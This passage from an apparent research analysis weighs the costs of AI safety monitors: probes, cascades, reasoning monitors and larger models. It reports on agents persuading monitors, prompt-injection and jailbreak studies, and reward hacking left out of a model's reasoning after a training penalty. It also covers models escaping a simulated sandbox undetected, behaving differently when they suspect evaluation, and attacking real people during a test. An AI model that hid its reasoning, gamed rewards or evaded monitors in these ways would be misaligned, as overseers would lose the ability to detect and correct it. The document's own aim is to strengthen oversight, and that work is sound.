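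The cost figures are less consistent than Anthropic's. If the requests sent to Flash were of average length, sending 8% of all requests would cost about one-twelfth as much as sending all of them, not the reported one-fiftieth. An appendix gives the share as about 3% for the same setting, which would reduce the cost to about one thirty-third. The rest of the difference may come from length, because the test data included prompts of around a million tokens. If the probe classified most of these without Flash, Flash would have processed far less than 3% of the text.

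Flash also did better than the larger Pro model at every cost level in the cascade, even though the researchers did not count the cost of Pro's reasoning tokens. Pro raised fewer false alarms but missed more attacks, so the ranking, and any conclusion about model size or reasoning, depends on how much each error matters. When Kramár and colleagues gave misses one-fifth as much weight, Pro's error was 0.94% and Flash's was 1.32%.

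With those weights, the probe beat both, at 0.88%. The researchers could choose a new threshold for the probe but not for the language models, which gave only a yes or no. They also tried eight other sets of instructions for the language models. These changed the balance between false alarms and misses, but none reduced both.

A probe that uses little compute still needs good design. The simplest probe, which averages a score over all tokens, missed 99% of attacks inside very long prompts because the harmful part was a small share of the text. The probe the researchers chose uses the highest score in any short stretch of text, and it missed 3%. Training an older type of probe directly on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

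### OpenAI's Safety Reasoner

OpenAI spends more of its monitoring budget on reasoning. Its internal monitor, Safety Reasoner, applies a written policy in the same way as the public gpt-oss-safeguard models. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding judgments that matched those of human experts.

Safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of total compute in some of OpenAI's recent launches. If the total includes the monitor, safety reasoning at its peak used about 19% as much compute as everything else. That is close to the overhead of Anthropic's first classifiers and far above the 1% that Anthropic estimates for its probe system.

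The company accepts this partly because it can change the policy faster than it could retrain a classifier. When it releases a new model, it often starts with strict rules and a lot of compute, then adjusts the rules as it learns about the risks. This fits the earlier results on unfamiliar policies.

OpenAI also limits how often Safety Reasoner runs. For topics such as biology and self-harm, small classifiers pick out the relevant content, and the monitor reviews only that. When waiting for a verdict would slow the product down, the monitor sometimes runs in the background, and OpenAI intervenes afterward if the monitor finds a problem. The monitor checks images and video in steps as they are generated.

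OpenAI used both a large model and reasoning to monitor its own coding agents. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that GPT-5.4 Thinking reviewed sessions after they ended and sent suspicious ones to people.

### The missing comparison

No operator has published results comparing a small monitor that reasons with a larger one that answers directly at the same cost. Companies choose a design that works for their product and have little reason to keep paying for the alternative. They also rarely publish the prices, token counts and thresholds that an outsider would need to make the comparison.

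Auto mode would be a good place to run the test. The filter flags about 850 of every 10,000 harmless actions, and Anthropic could send its flagged cases both to the current reasoning stage and to a larger direct model. It could then set the larger model's threshold to keep the full pipeline's false-alarm rate at 0.4%, and compare the misses and the cost. The 52 overeager actions would be too few for this comparison, because miss rates of 17% and 10% would differ by fewer than four actions. Showing that such a difference wasn't chance could take several hundred examples.

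Even a larger collection would include only the dangerous actions that someone had noticed. Anthropic found its 52 examples because an employee objected or a later review flagged them. If the actions no one noticed are also harder for the monitor to recognize, its real miss rate is higher than 17%.

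## Whether the monitored model can manipulate a reasoning monitor

An agent writes much of the text that its monitor reads, so it can influence the verdict without any access to the monitor. It can do this unintentionally, since an honest but mistaken explanation of why a deletion is safe can mislead a monitor as easily as a lie can. Web pages and files that the agent reads can influence the verdict too, if the monitor sees them.

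Reasoning could make a monitor easier to mislead if the monitor uses a false claim as a premise, or harder to mislead if it checks the claim.

### Four possible weaknesses

A monitor may accept the agent's justification for a harmful action. A larger monitor that gives direct verdicts can make the same mistake, because it reads the same justification. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the security test it was taking. When the researchers simulated the test again, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated too. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A reasoning monitor could compare the model's claim that its targets were simulated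 with the rest of the transcript. But reasoning doesn't guarantee a careful check, since auto mode's reasoning stage accepted weak evidence of the user's permission.

Some inputs may make a monitor reason for longer, which raises its cost. Suppose a monitor reads 2,000 tokens and normally writes 500, with output tokens priced at five times input tokens. Each verdict then costs as much as 4,500 input tokens. If the monitor wrote 16,000 tokens in 5% of cases instead, the average cost would rise by 86%. A limit of 2,000 reasoning tokens would hold the increase to 8%, but the operator would have to decide what to do with cases that reach the limit. A direct monitor writes only two or three tokens, so inputs can't raise its cost by prolonging its reasoning. Longer transcripts still raise its cost, and each extra token costs more on a larger model.

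A monitor may also share blind spots with the agent, especially if the same company trained both on similar data. This risk depends on how the two models are related, so a direct monitor is just as exposed. A larger monitor may be more exposed if the only large model available is the agent itself or a close relative. A small monitor from another developer might miss different things, though nine judges from seven model families made many of the same errors in Kohli's experiment. Extra reasoning may not remove a shared error, because the same model produces the reasoning.

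A monitor's written reasons may not reflect how it reached its verdict. ARBITER's final label, for example, sometimes contradicted its own comparison of the two arguments. A direct monitor writes no reasons, so it can't mislead a reviewer this way, but it also gives the reviewer nothing to check. The mismatch is most harmful when people approve a verdict because the explanation sounds sensible. Operators can test the verdicts on labeled cases instead of relying on the explanations.

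### OpenAI's tests of longer reasoning

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, OpenAI, January 2025) was the first large study of whether reasoning protects a model from attacks. The researchers tested two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, and varied how much they reasoned. An attacker controlled part of each input and tried to cause a wrong answer. The researchers did not train the models to resist these attacks.

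In one set of tasks, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked block of text written by the attacker. In another, it had to answer a question from a web page that contained planted instructions. The attacker wanted one particular output in both, so it was clear whether an attack had succeeded. In most of these settings, the attacker's success rate fell toward zero as reasoning increased. It sometimes rose first, apparently because a model that reasoned very little couldn't carry out the attacker's more complicated instructions.

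The researchers also had 40 people try to make o1-preview violate its content policies at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. The testers collected 20 successful prompts at each level. The researchers then tested the model at each level on the 80 prompts that had worked at the other four levels.

| Measure | Level 1 (least reasoning) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most reasoning) |
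|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The highest level of reasoning doubled the effort the testers needed but did not stop them. Most of the improvement on prompts from other levels had come by level 3. The top three levels differ by about two prompts out of 80, which could easily be due to chance.

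More reasoning didn't help when the policy was ambiguous. An automated attacker looking for harmful information needed only a few attempts to get it, however much the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the policy not clearly forbidding answers to requests that also have legitimate uses. Many of a monitor's hardest cases are ambiguous in the same way, including the request to clean up old branches.

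At every level except the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often on average in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in cases with a typical amount. The cases with the most reasoning may simply have been harder, but the researchers also saw models get stuck in unproductive loops. A limit on reasoning tokens might therefore control costs without losing many correct verdicts. The researchers also suggest watching for unusually short reasoning, since an attacker benefits when the model thinks less.

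The study did not compare reasoning with a larger model, but it cites earlier work on model size. Howe and colleagues found in 2024 that without training against attacks, larger models were "modestly more robust on most tasks", though not reliably. Another study found that models trained with more computation did worse on tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). On this evidence, an operator worried about hostile text gets more protection from reasoning than from a larger model. However, the models in these experiments were doing tasks or answering users, not judging another model's transcript.

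### Later tests on open models

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the experiment on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set a limit between 100 and 16,000 reasoning tokens. If a model stopped reasoning early, they added "Wait" to make it continue, and when it reached the limit they made it answer.

In one test, each input contained a main instruction, some data, and an unrelated instruction hidden in the data. QwQ-32B ignored the hidden instruction about 35% of the time with 100 reasoning tokens and about 75% with 16,000. In another test, where users tried to extract a secret from the model's instructions, it kept the secret about 60% of the time with the shortest reasoning and 80% with the longest. Longer reasoning made almost no difference for openly harmful requests. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them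 at every length.

The prompts included an explicit rule against following instructions in the data, and Wu and colleagues attribute most of the first improvement to this rule. Longer reasoning gave the model more opportunity to identify the rule and apply it. A monitor's operator can add a similar rule in a few dozen input tokens, whether or not the monitor reasons.

On a 2,000-token transcript, a 32-billion-parameter monitor that writes 16,000 tokens of reasoning uses as much computation as a 288-billion-parameter monitor that gives its verdict without reasoning first. Wu and colleagues did not test a non-reasoning monitor of that size, so their results show that reasoning helps but not that it was the best use of the computation.

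*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helped most when a model was already fairly robust, and that model size did not explain the pattern. It proposes that reasoning helps more when the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data, because the model can then recognize them and apply its instructions. If so, an operator would get more protection from each reasoning token by first fine-tuning the monitor on examples of hostile text.

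Longer reasoning can do harm if outsiders can see it. When Wu and colleagues checked the reasoning itself for forbidden content, one 14-billion-parameter model's robustness to planted instructions fell from about 90% with 100 tokens to below 20% with 16,000. If every token has at least a probability p of containing something forbidden, the chance that it appears somewhere in L tokens is at least

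1 − (1 − p)^L

If p is 1 in 10,000, this probability is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. A stray sentence in a monitor's reasoning does no damage as long as the final verdict is right and nobody else reads the sentence. It could do damage if the monitor can use tools while it reasons, or if its reasoning goes back to the agent. Auto mode gives the agent a reason for each block. An operator who does the same could return a short explanation and keep the full reasoning private.

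### Bias in judges

Features unrelated to harm, such as the order of the text or a confident tone, can also sway a monitor. Reasoning doesn't reliably prevent this. In the earlier example of the two advertisements, o3-mini's written reasoning supported such a bias instead of correcting it.

Training another model against a judge is a harsher test, because the model gets thousands of chances to find whatever the judge wrongly rewards. Direct judges resisted this better in the story experiment, while reasoning judges did better on general chat. Even on general chat, though, the models in training learned to mislead a large reference judge that reasoned.

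Operators can run a simpler test on their own monitors, using only labeled transcripts they already have. The monitor judges each transcript with and without the agent's explanations, and the operator counts how many correct verdicts become wrong when the explanations are included. Running this test on a small reasoning monitor and a larger direct one, with both set to the same false-alarm rate, shows which one the explanations mislead more.

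### What auto mode's monitor doesn't read

Anthropic keeps the agent's persuasive explanations from auto mode's monitor by withholding the agent's prose. It also withholds the results that the agent's tools return. The monitor therefore never receives the agent's claim that "the user implicitly approved this earlier" or an instruction planted in a web page.

Anthropic also tested a version that included the agent's messages and the tool results, and it did worse on the set of overeager actions. Anthropic thinks a shorter transcript is easier to read and makes the agent's framing less likely to affect the verdict. It has not published the size of the drop or separated the effect of the agent's messages from that of the tool results, so the agent's persuasion may account for only part of the drop. The result still shows that more information can make a monitor less accurate, and longer reasoning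 or a larger model would not necessarily fix that.

Shorter input also saves money. If removing prose and results shortens a transcript from 20,000 tokens to 2,000, a 70-billion-parameter model could give a direct verdict on the short version with less computation than an 8-billion-parameter model needs just to read the long one. An operator who trims the input may be able to use the larger model without increasing the budget.

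The main drawback of hiding tool results from the monitor is that it can't always tell where the agent got its information. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the monitor can't tell whether the agent found it in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. The list would settle the question, but it is a tool result. Anthropic accepts this drawback to protect the monitor from instructions planted in tool results.

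Some harm is also visible only in what the agent writes. An agent might upload a file with a routine-looking command and state its harmful purpose in its reasoning. Auto mode's monitor, which reads commands, would miss this, but a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning could catch it. Auto mode's monitor has the advantage if the agent hides its purpose but runs an obviously destructive command. Anthropic regards the two kinds of monitoring as complementary.

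Other parts of auto mode make up for some of the missing input. A separate probe scans tool results before the agent reads them and warns the agent if they seem to contain planted instructions. The monitor is also instructed to judge a command by its real effect, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the monitor evaluates the script.

Choosing the right input for the monitor gets harder when one agent delegates work to another. The second agent receives the first agent's instructions where a user's message normally appears, so everything it does looks authorized. Anthropic therefore runs the monitor when the first agent delegates, while the user's original request is still available for comparison. It runs the monitor again on the second agent's actions before the results return to the first agent, in case something the second agent read has changed its behavior.

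### Google's accidental penalty

Many operators want their monitors to read the agent's reasoning, because it can reveal a plan before the agent acts. This works only if the agent writes the plan down. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task without doing it properly, to a model's written reasoning. Under such a penalty, a model can score better by reward hacking less or by mentioning it less.

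*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46, while the mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to 80.

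In a comparable run where the training process couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate, so the penalty is the likely cause. It was a small run that didn't contribute to any product, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models. There were also only two runs, but the effect is large and in the direction you would expect from the incentive.

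A monitor's verdict can depend only on its input and on chance. If a harmful case and a harmless one give it exactly the same text, it must flag both at the same rate, however large it is and however long it reasons. Let v be the share of harmful cases that leave evidence in the text, c the catch rate on those cases, and f the false-alarm rate. If the remaining harmful cases look just like harmless ones, then

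catch rate = v × c + (1 − v) × f

Google measured how often the model mentioned its shortcuts in its reasoning. At those rates, a monitor that reads only the reasoning, has a false-alarm rate of 1% and catches 80% of mentioned shortcuts would catch 71% of all shortcuts at the start of training and 51% at the end. A monitor that caught every mentioned shortcut would raise the final figure only to 64%, still below what the weaker monitor achieved at the start. In practice, when the model doesn't mention a shortcut, its reasoning may still contain subtle hints that a better monitor could use, but spending more can't recover evidence that isn't in the text.

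The shortcuts were still visible in the model's solutions, so Google could count the ones its reasoning didn't mention. An operator in this position would therefore do better to pay for a monitor that reads the solutions than for a better monitor of the reasoning. The developer could also avoid the problem by not penalizing the reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) had already warned that useful written reasoning may be fragile, and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect it.

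### The UK AI Security Institute's December 2026 report

Even without such a penalty, models are becoming harder to monitor. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report on the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests of new models. They conclude that many of the properties that make agents easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the Institute had expected.

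Models need to write out their steps to solve hard problems, but *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, which covers work by Google DeepMind's alignment team, describes two limits of relying on this. If a task is too hard to do without written reasoning, the relevant information must be somewhere in the text, but people may not be able to understand it. And as models improve, they can do harder tasks without writing anything.

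The Institute measured this with mathematics problems. According to 凤凰网's news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The best earlier model could only solve problems that would take such a student six minutes. Planning a harmful action is different from solving a mathematics problem, but the result suggests that models can now do much more thinking that doesn't appear in the text a monitor reads.

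Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when the researchers told them to, but they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The test doesn't show how often models do this without being told to.

In another experiment, a monitor read only the agents' actions while they tried to leave a simulated sandbox. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to take part, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The researchers tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. The experiment compares agents, so it doesn't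 show whether a larger monitor or one that reasoned more would have caught the escapes this monitor missed.

Agents may also behave differently when they know about the monitor. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored. In 96% of runs in one of the Institute's tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A monitor's catch rate in staged tests may therefore be a poor estimate of its catch rate in real use, and a larger test set wouldn't correct the error.

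In OpenAI's own evaluations, Astra's reasoning contained less incriminating information about its misbehavior than earlier models' reasoning did, according to the system card quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*. Google DeepMind also acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors. But when OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with records of their own activity, their reasoning still revealed the attempts, and the independent evaluator METR found no evidence that they had successfully altered the reasoning itself.

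The Institute still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehavior that is hard to hide or that takes long reasoning to carry out, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. This makes the operator's choice of what the monitor reads more important over time. A small reasoning monitor and a large direct one both miss more misbehavior when evidence disappears from the agent's text. Either can catch some of it if the operator also provides records that the agent doesn't write, such as a server's log of which files changed.

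## Dividing a fixed budget

An operator wants to catch as many harmful cases as possible while keeping the average cost per case and the false-alarm rate within set limits. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, state nearly the same problem for monitors of software agents. They maximize the catch rate under a limit on false alarms, but treat cost separately. They count a catch only if the monitor raises a flag between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harm.

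A limit on false alarms can rule out a monitor regardless of budget. Most of the monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested had a usable threshold when the limit was 10%. At 2%, five of the six main combinations of monitor design and attack type had no usable threshold on Google's Gemma 4, because too many harmless transcripts got the highest possible score.

### Where the next unit of money should go

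Suppose the operator splits the budget between a larger model and more reasoning. If spending one more unit on size would raise the catch rate by 3 points, and spending one unit less on reasoning would lower it by 1 point, moving that unit gains 2 points. The operator should keep moving money until an extra unit would raise the catch rate equally whether spent on size or reasoning, or until nothing remains to move. After each change, the operator should reset the threshold to keep the false-alarm rate the same.

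This works because returns usually diminish. Pramod and colleagues ran four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 as monitors. Each read the transcript so far and wrote a few sentences before scoring the agent's latest action. The table shows their catch rates when false alarms are limited to 10%. In a split task, a user divides a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. In a prompt injection, a tool result contains planted instructions.

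| Monitor size | Split tasks | Prompt injections |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 77.9% | 46.3% |
| 4B | 89.5% | 72.9% |
| 9B | 92.6% | 87.8% |
| 27B | 94.9% | 99.8% |

On prompt injections, increasing the monitor's size from 2 to 4 billion parameters added about 13 points per extra billion, while going from 9 to 27 billion added 0.7 points per extra billion. On split tasks, that last increase added 0.1 points per extra billion. An operator who mainly expects split tasks should therefore stop increasing the model's size much earlier than one who expects injections.

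Some improvements need no extra budget and should be made before adding reasoning or moving to a larger model. When Pramod and colleagues asked Gemma 4 to judge the agent's latest action instead of the whole conversation, its AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.99 on prompt injections and fell by less than 0.01 on split tasks. The change also reduced the number of checks, since the monitor no longer scored messages from users and tools.

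The rule can fail when purchases come in large steps or depend on each other. Models come in only a few sizes, so an operator may have to compare whole combinations of model size and amount of reasoning. In a cascade, improving the second monitor doesn't help with cases the first monitor never passes on.

### The cost and the ceiling of a cascade

Let the filter, the monitor that screens everything, cost c₁ per case. Let the second stage cost c₂ per case it receives, and let f be the share of cases the filter escalates. Then

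average cost = c₁ + f × c₂

If only the second stage can flag a case, a harmful case must get through both stages to be caught:

catch rate = (filter's catch rate) × (share of those catches the second stage keeps)

The share can't exceed 1, so the catch rate can't exceed the filter's. False alarms multiply in the same way.

When harm is rare, almost all escalated cases are false alarms, so f is close to the filter's false-alarm rate. *StepShield* (2026) describes a filter of fixed text patterns that costs almost nothing to run. It settles 74.2% of an agent's steps and sends the rest to a language model at $0.0003 per step. This cuts the average cost per thousand steps from 30 cents to about 8, and the saving hardly changes with the share of harmful steps. But the saving doesn't measure how much harm the patterns let through.

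In a longer cascade, the operator also has to decide how many harmful cases each stage may miss. To keep 95% of them through four equally strict stages, each stage must keep 98.7% of those it receives. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) studied a related problem, stopping agent runs that are likely to fail, using cascades of probes that had to meet an overall recall target. Dividing the permitted losses unevenly among the stages saved more computation than dividing them equally in all 24 configurations. The equal division saved almost nothing because it was too strict at some stages and too lenient at others. A monitoring cascade could likewise allow more misses at the stage where each allowed miss saves the most money.

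### A budget for auto mode

According to Anthropic's published rates for auto mode, the filter catches 93.4% of real overeager actions and the full pipeline catches 83%, so the reasoning stage keeps about 89% of the true flags. The reasoning stage also lowers the false-alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%, keeping about 4.7% of the false flags.

Suppose the filter's direct verdict uses one unit of the budget and reasoning uses five. The cascade then uses 1 + 0.085 × 5, or about 1.43 units per action, compared with 5 for reasoning about every action.

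The next table shows four ways to spend more. It assumes that the filter's escalation rate stays at 8.5%, that the false-alarm rate stays within its limit, and that the current reasoning stage would recognize 89% of any harmful actions it received. The gains for larger models are upper limits because they assume that the larger model eliminates the type of mistake it is meant to reduce.

| Change | Extra cost in units | Added catch rate | Points per unit |
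|---|---|---|---|
| Reason about a random 2% of unflagged actions | 0.09 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Drop the filter and reason about every action | 3.57 | 5.9 | 1.6 |
| Use a filter at four times the price | 3.00 | up to 5.9 | up to 2.0 |
| Use a second stage at four times the price | 1.28 | up to 10.4 | up to 8.2 |

Using a larger model for the second, reasoning stage has the most potential because that stage runs on only 8.5% of actions and currently misses more actions that should be caught than the filter does. The actual gain could be much smaller, since most of the reasoning stage's misses come from misjudging what the user permitted, which a larger model may not fix. If it fixed a quarter of them, the gain would be 2.0 points per unit, no better than a perfect filter. A different model would also cost more to run because it couldn't reuse the filter's cached input.

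The random checks add so little because few harmful actions are left to find. The filter misses 6.6% of harmful actions, the random checks cover 2% of those, and the reasoning stage flags 89% of the harmful actions it checks, so the catch rate rises by only 0.12 percentage points. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, the operator would catch one more harmful action for roughly every 850,000 actions. Sending the filter's next most suspicious 2% to the reasoning stage instead would probably work better. If those contained a fifth of the missed actions, the catch rate would rise by 1.2 points on the same budget.

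The operator could also replace the cascade with a direct monitor and a stricter threshold. With a budget of 1.43 units, that monitor could cost 43% more per token than the filter. But when neighboring models differ in price by a factor of four, there may be no model at that price. The cascade lets the operator spend an amount between the prices of two models.

### When a larger filter is worth buying

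A larger filter is the better use of the budget when the current one misses many harmful cases. Suppose the 2-billion-parameter Qwen monitor filtered for prompt injections, using one unit of budget and escalating 10% of cases to a five-unit second stage that confirmed 89% of the injections the filter flagged. The cascade would use 1.5 units and catch 41% of injections. A second stage that confirmed all of them would raise that only to 46%, because the filter misses the rest. With the 4-billion-parameter monitor as the filter, at two units, the cascade would use 2.5 units and catch 65%.

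Fewer escalations are a much weaker reason to use a larger filter. Auto mode's escalations use 0.43 units per action in this example, so a filter that raised no false alarms would save at most that much. A filter that uses more than 1.43 units is therefore worthwhile only if it also catches more. The savings are larger if the second stage uses many more units. At 50 units per case, reducing escalations from 8.5% to 3% would save 2.75 units per action, almost enough to offset quadrupling the units the filter uses.

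Escalating more requests to the stronger model can make a monitor less accurate, even when the budget allows it. Kramár and colleagues found that the weighted error of Google's cascade rose once more than an optimal share of requests went from the probe to the language model. Similarly, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues report in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that some of their two-stage systems did slightly better than the strongest classifier alone, because the filter removed false alarms that the stronger classifier would have raised.

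### Probes as a third purchase

An operator who runs the monitored model can also spend part of the budget on a probe. A probe reads the model's internal states, so on a large model it can use much of that model's knowledge with almost no extra compute.

Cunningham and colleagues compared probes with separate classifiers for detecting requests about biological weapons. They trained both on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful, and tested them on disguised requests, including real attacks by paid testers. They scored each detector by its average catch rate across false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10%, giving equal weight to each tenfold range.

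The best low-compute probe scores every token, smooths the scores along the text and takes the highest. It did better than a separate classifier that used 2% of the large model's compute, but worse than one that used 9%. A probe that averaged over the whole text did worse than the smallest classifier, which used 0.6%. The researchers also retrained a copy of the model's final layer as a classifier, sharing the rest of the model. It roughly matched a separate classifier that used 25% of the compute. Retraining up to 16 layers did not clearly improve performance.

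The retrained layer and much smaller classifiers fitted their training data about equally poorly, but the retrained layer handled unfamiliar attacks far better. The researchers attribute this to the larger model beneath the layer. If they are right, reusing a large model's computation provides some of the benefit of a large monitor.

The more a filter costs to run, the fewer cases the operator can escalate on a fixed budget. The table applies the cascade formula to the paper's illustrative costs, with the full-size classifier as the second stage. Costs are shown as shares of the cost of running that classifier on every case.

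| Filter | Filter's cost | Can escalate on a 5% budget | Can escalate on a 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed probe | 0.1% | 4.9% | 9.9% |
| Small separate classifier | 2% | 3.0% | 8.0% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | 0.75% | 5.75% |
| Medium separate classifier | 9% | Over budget | 1.0% |

This explains why the smoothed probe was the best filter on budgets below 5%, although the retrained layer was more accurate. On larger budgets, the retrained layer generally did better. Either one reduced the cost of the full-size classifier more than tenfold with little loss of performance.

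These results come from prompts alone, not replies, and nobody attacked the probes directly. The small classifiers were also trained on less data than a company would use to run them at scale, so better training could close some of the gap.

### Probes with adjustable computation

Probes can also use more computation on difficult cases. A linear probe multiplies each number in the model's internal state by a weight and adds up the results. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) add terms for products of two numbers, then three, up to five. They call the result a truncated polynomial classifier, because the operator can stop after any term.

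They train the terms one at a time and freeze the earlier ones, so each shorter version also works as a classifier. When classifying a prompt, the probe can stop adding terms as soon as its estimated probability of harm is close enough to zero or one. At their settings, the full version needs about 257 times as much arithmetic as the linear probe. For an internal state of 5,000 numbers, that is about 1.3 million multiplications per prompt, a tiny fraction of the arithmetic needed to run a language model.

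Stopping early gave nearly the full version's accuracy for only slightly more computation than a linear probe. But the full version raised F1 only slightly on a public test of harmful prompts, by 0.8 points on Gemma 3, 0.04 on Qwen3, 1.4 on gpt-oss and 1.2 on Llama 3.2. Adding a term didn't always raise accuracy. The probe also reads an average over all tokens in the prompt, a design that failed badly on very long prompts in Google's tests.

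A better probe design may reduce error more than extra computation does. When Kramár and colleagues compared typical training runs, the best design reduced the weighted error from 6.4% to 2.5%. Training 100 copies of a probe from different random starting points and choosing the best on validation data typically reduced the error by only 0.3 percentage points.

### Labels or a larger model

Labeled examples are another way to improve a probe. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 models from five families with between 32 and one million labels. They define a probe's error as 1 − AUROC. With plenty of labels, the error follows

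E(N) = A × N^(−α)

where N is the monitored model's size in billions of parameters. For Qwen2.5 models and a test of whether factual statements are true, A is 0.15 and α is 0.22, so doubling the model's size reduces the error by about 14%. With D labels, the error is

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

The predicted error starts at 0.5, the error rate of guessing, and approaches E(N) as the number of labels grows. B is 3,400 for these models, so a probe on a 7-billion-parameter model should have an error of about 0.32 with 1,000 labels, 0.14 with 10,000 and 0.10 with 100,000. On a 72-billion-parameter model, the errors should be about 0.18, 0.08 and 0.06.

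The same formulas held for other tasks and model families, though the constants varied. Doubling a model's size reduced the error by 24% in one family and only 7% in another. After fitting the formulas to smaller models, Wu and Wei predicted the next larger model's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. They also predicted whether more labels or a larger model would reach a target error with less computation, and were right in 73% of 45 cases. That test excluded cases where the two options were close and counted only the computation for running the examples through the model, not the price of the labels.

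Most operators have a narrower choice because they select the monitored model for its usefulness to customers, not for how well a probe works on it. They can still buy labels, which are a one-time cost, whereas reasoning tokens cost money on every case. If a label costs $1, then 10,000 labels add a hundredth of a cent to each of 100 million cases. The formulas predict only AUROC, so the operator must still measure the catch rate at an acceptable false-alarm rate.

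### Long transcripts and short deadlines

Auto mode's figure of 1.43 units depends on how much reasoning costs relative to a direct verdict, which varies with input length. Suppose the monitor writes 500 reasoning tokens, output costs five times as much as input, and the reasoning stage rereads the filter's input at 10% of the normal price. The table gives the cost per case relative to a direct verdict on the same input, at auto mode's escalation rate.

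| Input length | Cascade | Reasoning about every case |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 3.1 | 26 |
| 2,000 tokens | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| 20,000 tokens | 1.02 | 1.13 |

On short messages, the cascade saves most of the money. On a 20,000-token transcript that the monitor reads once, it saves less than 10%, so the operator should choose whichever design catches more. By the exchange rate worked out earlier, a direct verdict from a model at four times the price per token costs less than this much reasoning when the input is shorter than about 830 tokens.

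Checking a transcript repeatedly also affects how to divide the budget. A transcript of 40 messages with 100 tokens each contains 4,000 tokens, but a monitor that rereads the transcript so far after each message processes 82,000. Caching reduces the compute needed for rereading but not for reasoning, so the cascade becomes more attractive.

A deadline can rule out reasoning that the budget allows. At 200 tokens per second, 500 reasoning tokens take 2.5 seconds. A cascade delays actions by about 0.2 seconds on average, but an escalated action still waits 2.5 seconds. If a command must run within one second, the operator can use a larger direct monitor as the second stage or limit reasoning to fewer than 200 tokens.

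Such a limit must leave the monitor enough tokens to give its verdict. Pramod and colleagues ran one Qwen3.6 monitor with its default reasoning on, and it used up its output allowance before giving a score. Its AUROC on split tasks fell from 0.97 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing, while its output rose from 3,900 to 13,900 tokens per transcript. They suggest detecting this failure by counting how many different scores a monitor produces, which requires no labels.

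### Rare harm and human review

When harm is rarer, auto mode's cascade uses more units for each harmful action it catches, although its average use per action hardly changes. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, the cascade uses about 1,700 units and raises about 5 false alarms per catch. At 1 in 100,000, it uses about 172,000 units and raises about 480 false alarms per catch.

If people review the flags, their time can cost more than all the computation. Suppose a review costs 1,000 units, where one unit is the cost of a direct verdict. Reviewing everything the filter flags would cost 85 units per action, while reviewing only what remains after the reasoning stage would cost 4. The reasoning stage therefore saves 81 units per action and costs 0.43. Reducing the final false-alarm rate from 0.4% to 0.3% would save another unit per action, enough to justify more than tripling the reasoning stage's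 cost.

An operator also has to decide which verdicts to send to people. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) estimates the probability that a moderation model's verdict is correct and weighs the cost of review against the cost of an undetected error. If reviewers always correct the error, review is worthwhile when

(probability that the verdict is wrong) × (cost of the error) > (cost of the review)

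If a review costs $5 and an error costs $500, people should check any verdict with more than a 1% chance of being wrong. This rule would fail if the monitor underestimated that chance, and reasoning tends to make monitors overconfident.

Reviewers make mistakes too. If they upheld only 80% of auto mode's correct flags, the catch rate would fall from 83% to 66%. An operator could also weight the catch rate by severity and reserve human review for the most serious flags. For example, when Anthropic graded real sessions, it scored harm from 0 to 10, with deleting rows from a production database at 7 and leaking a company's entire source code at 10.

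### Errors that both stages share

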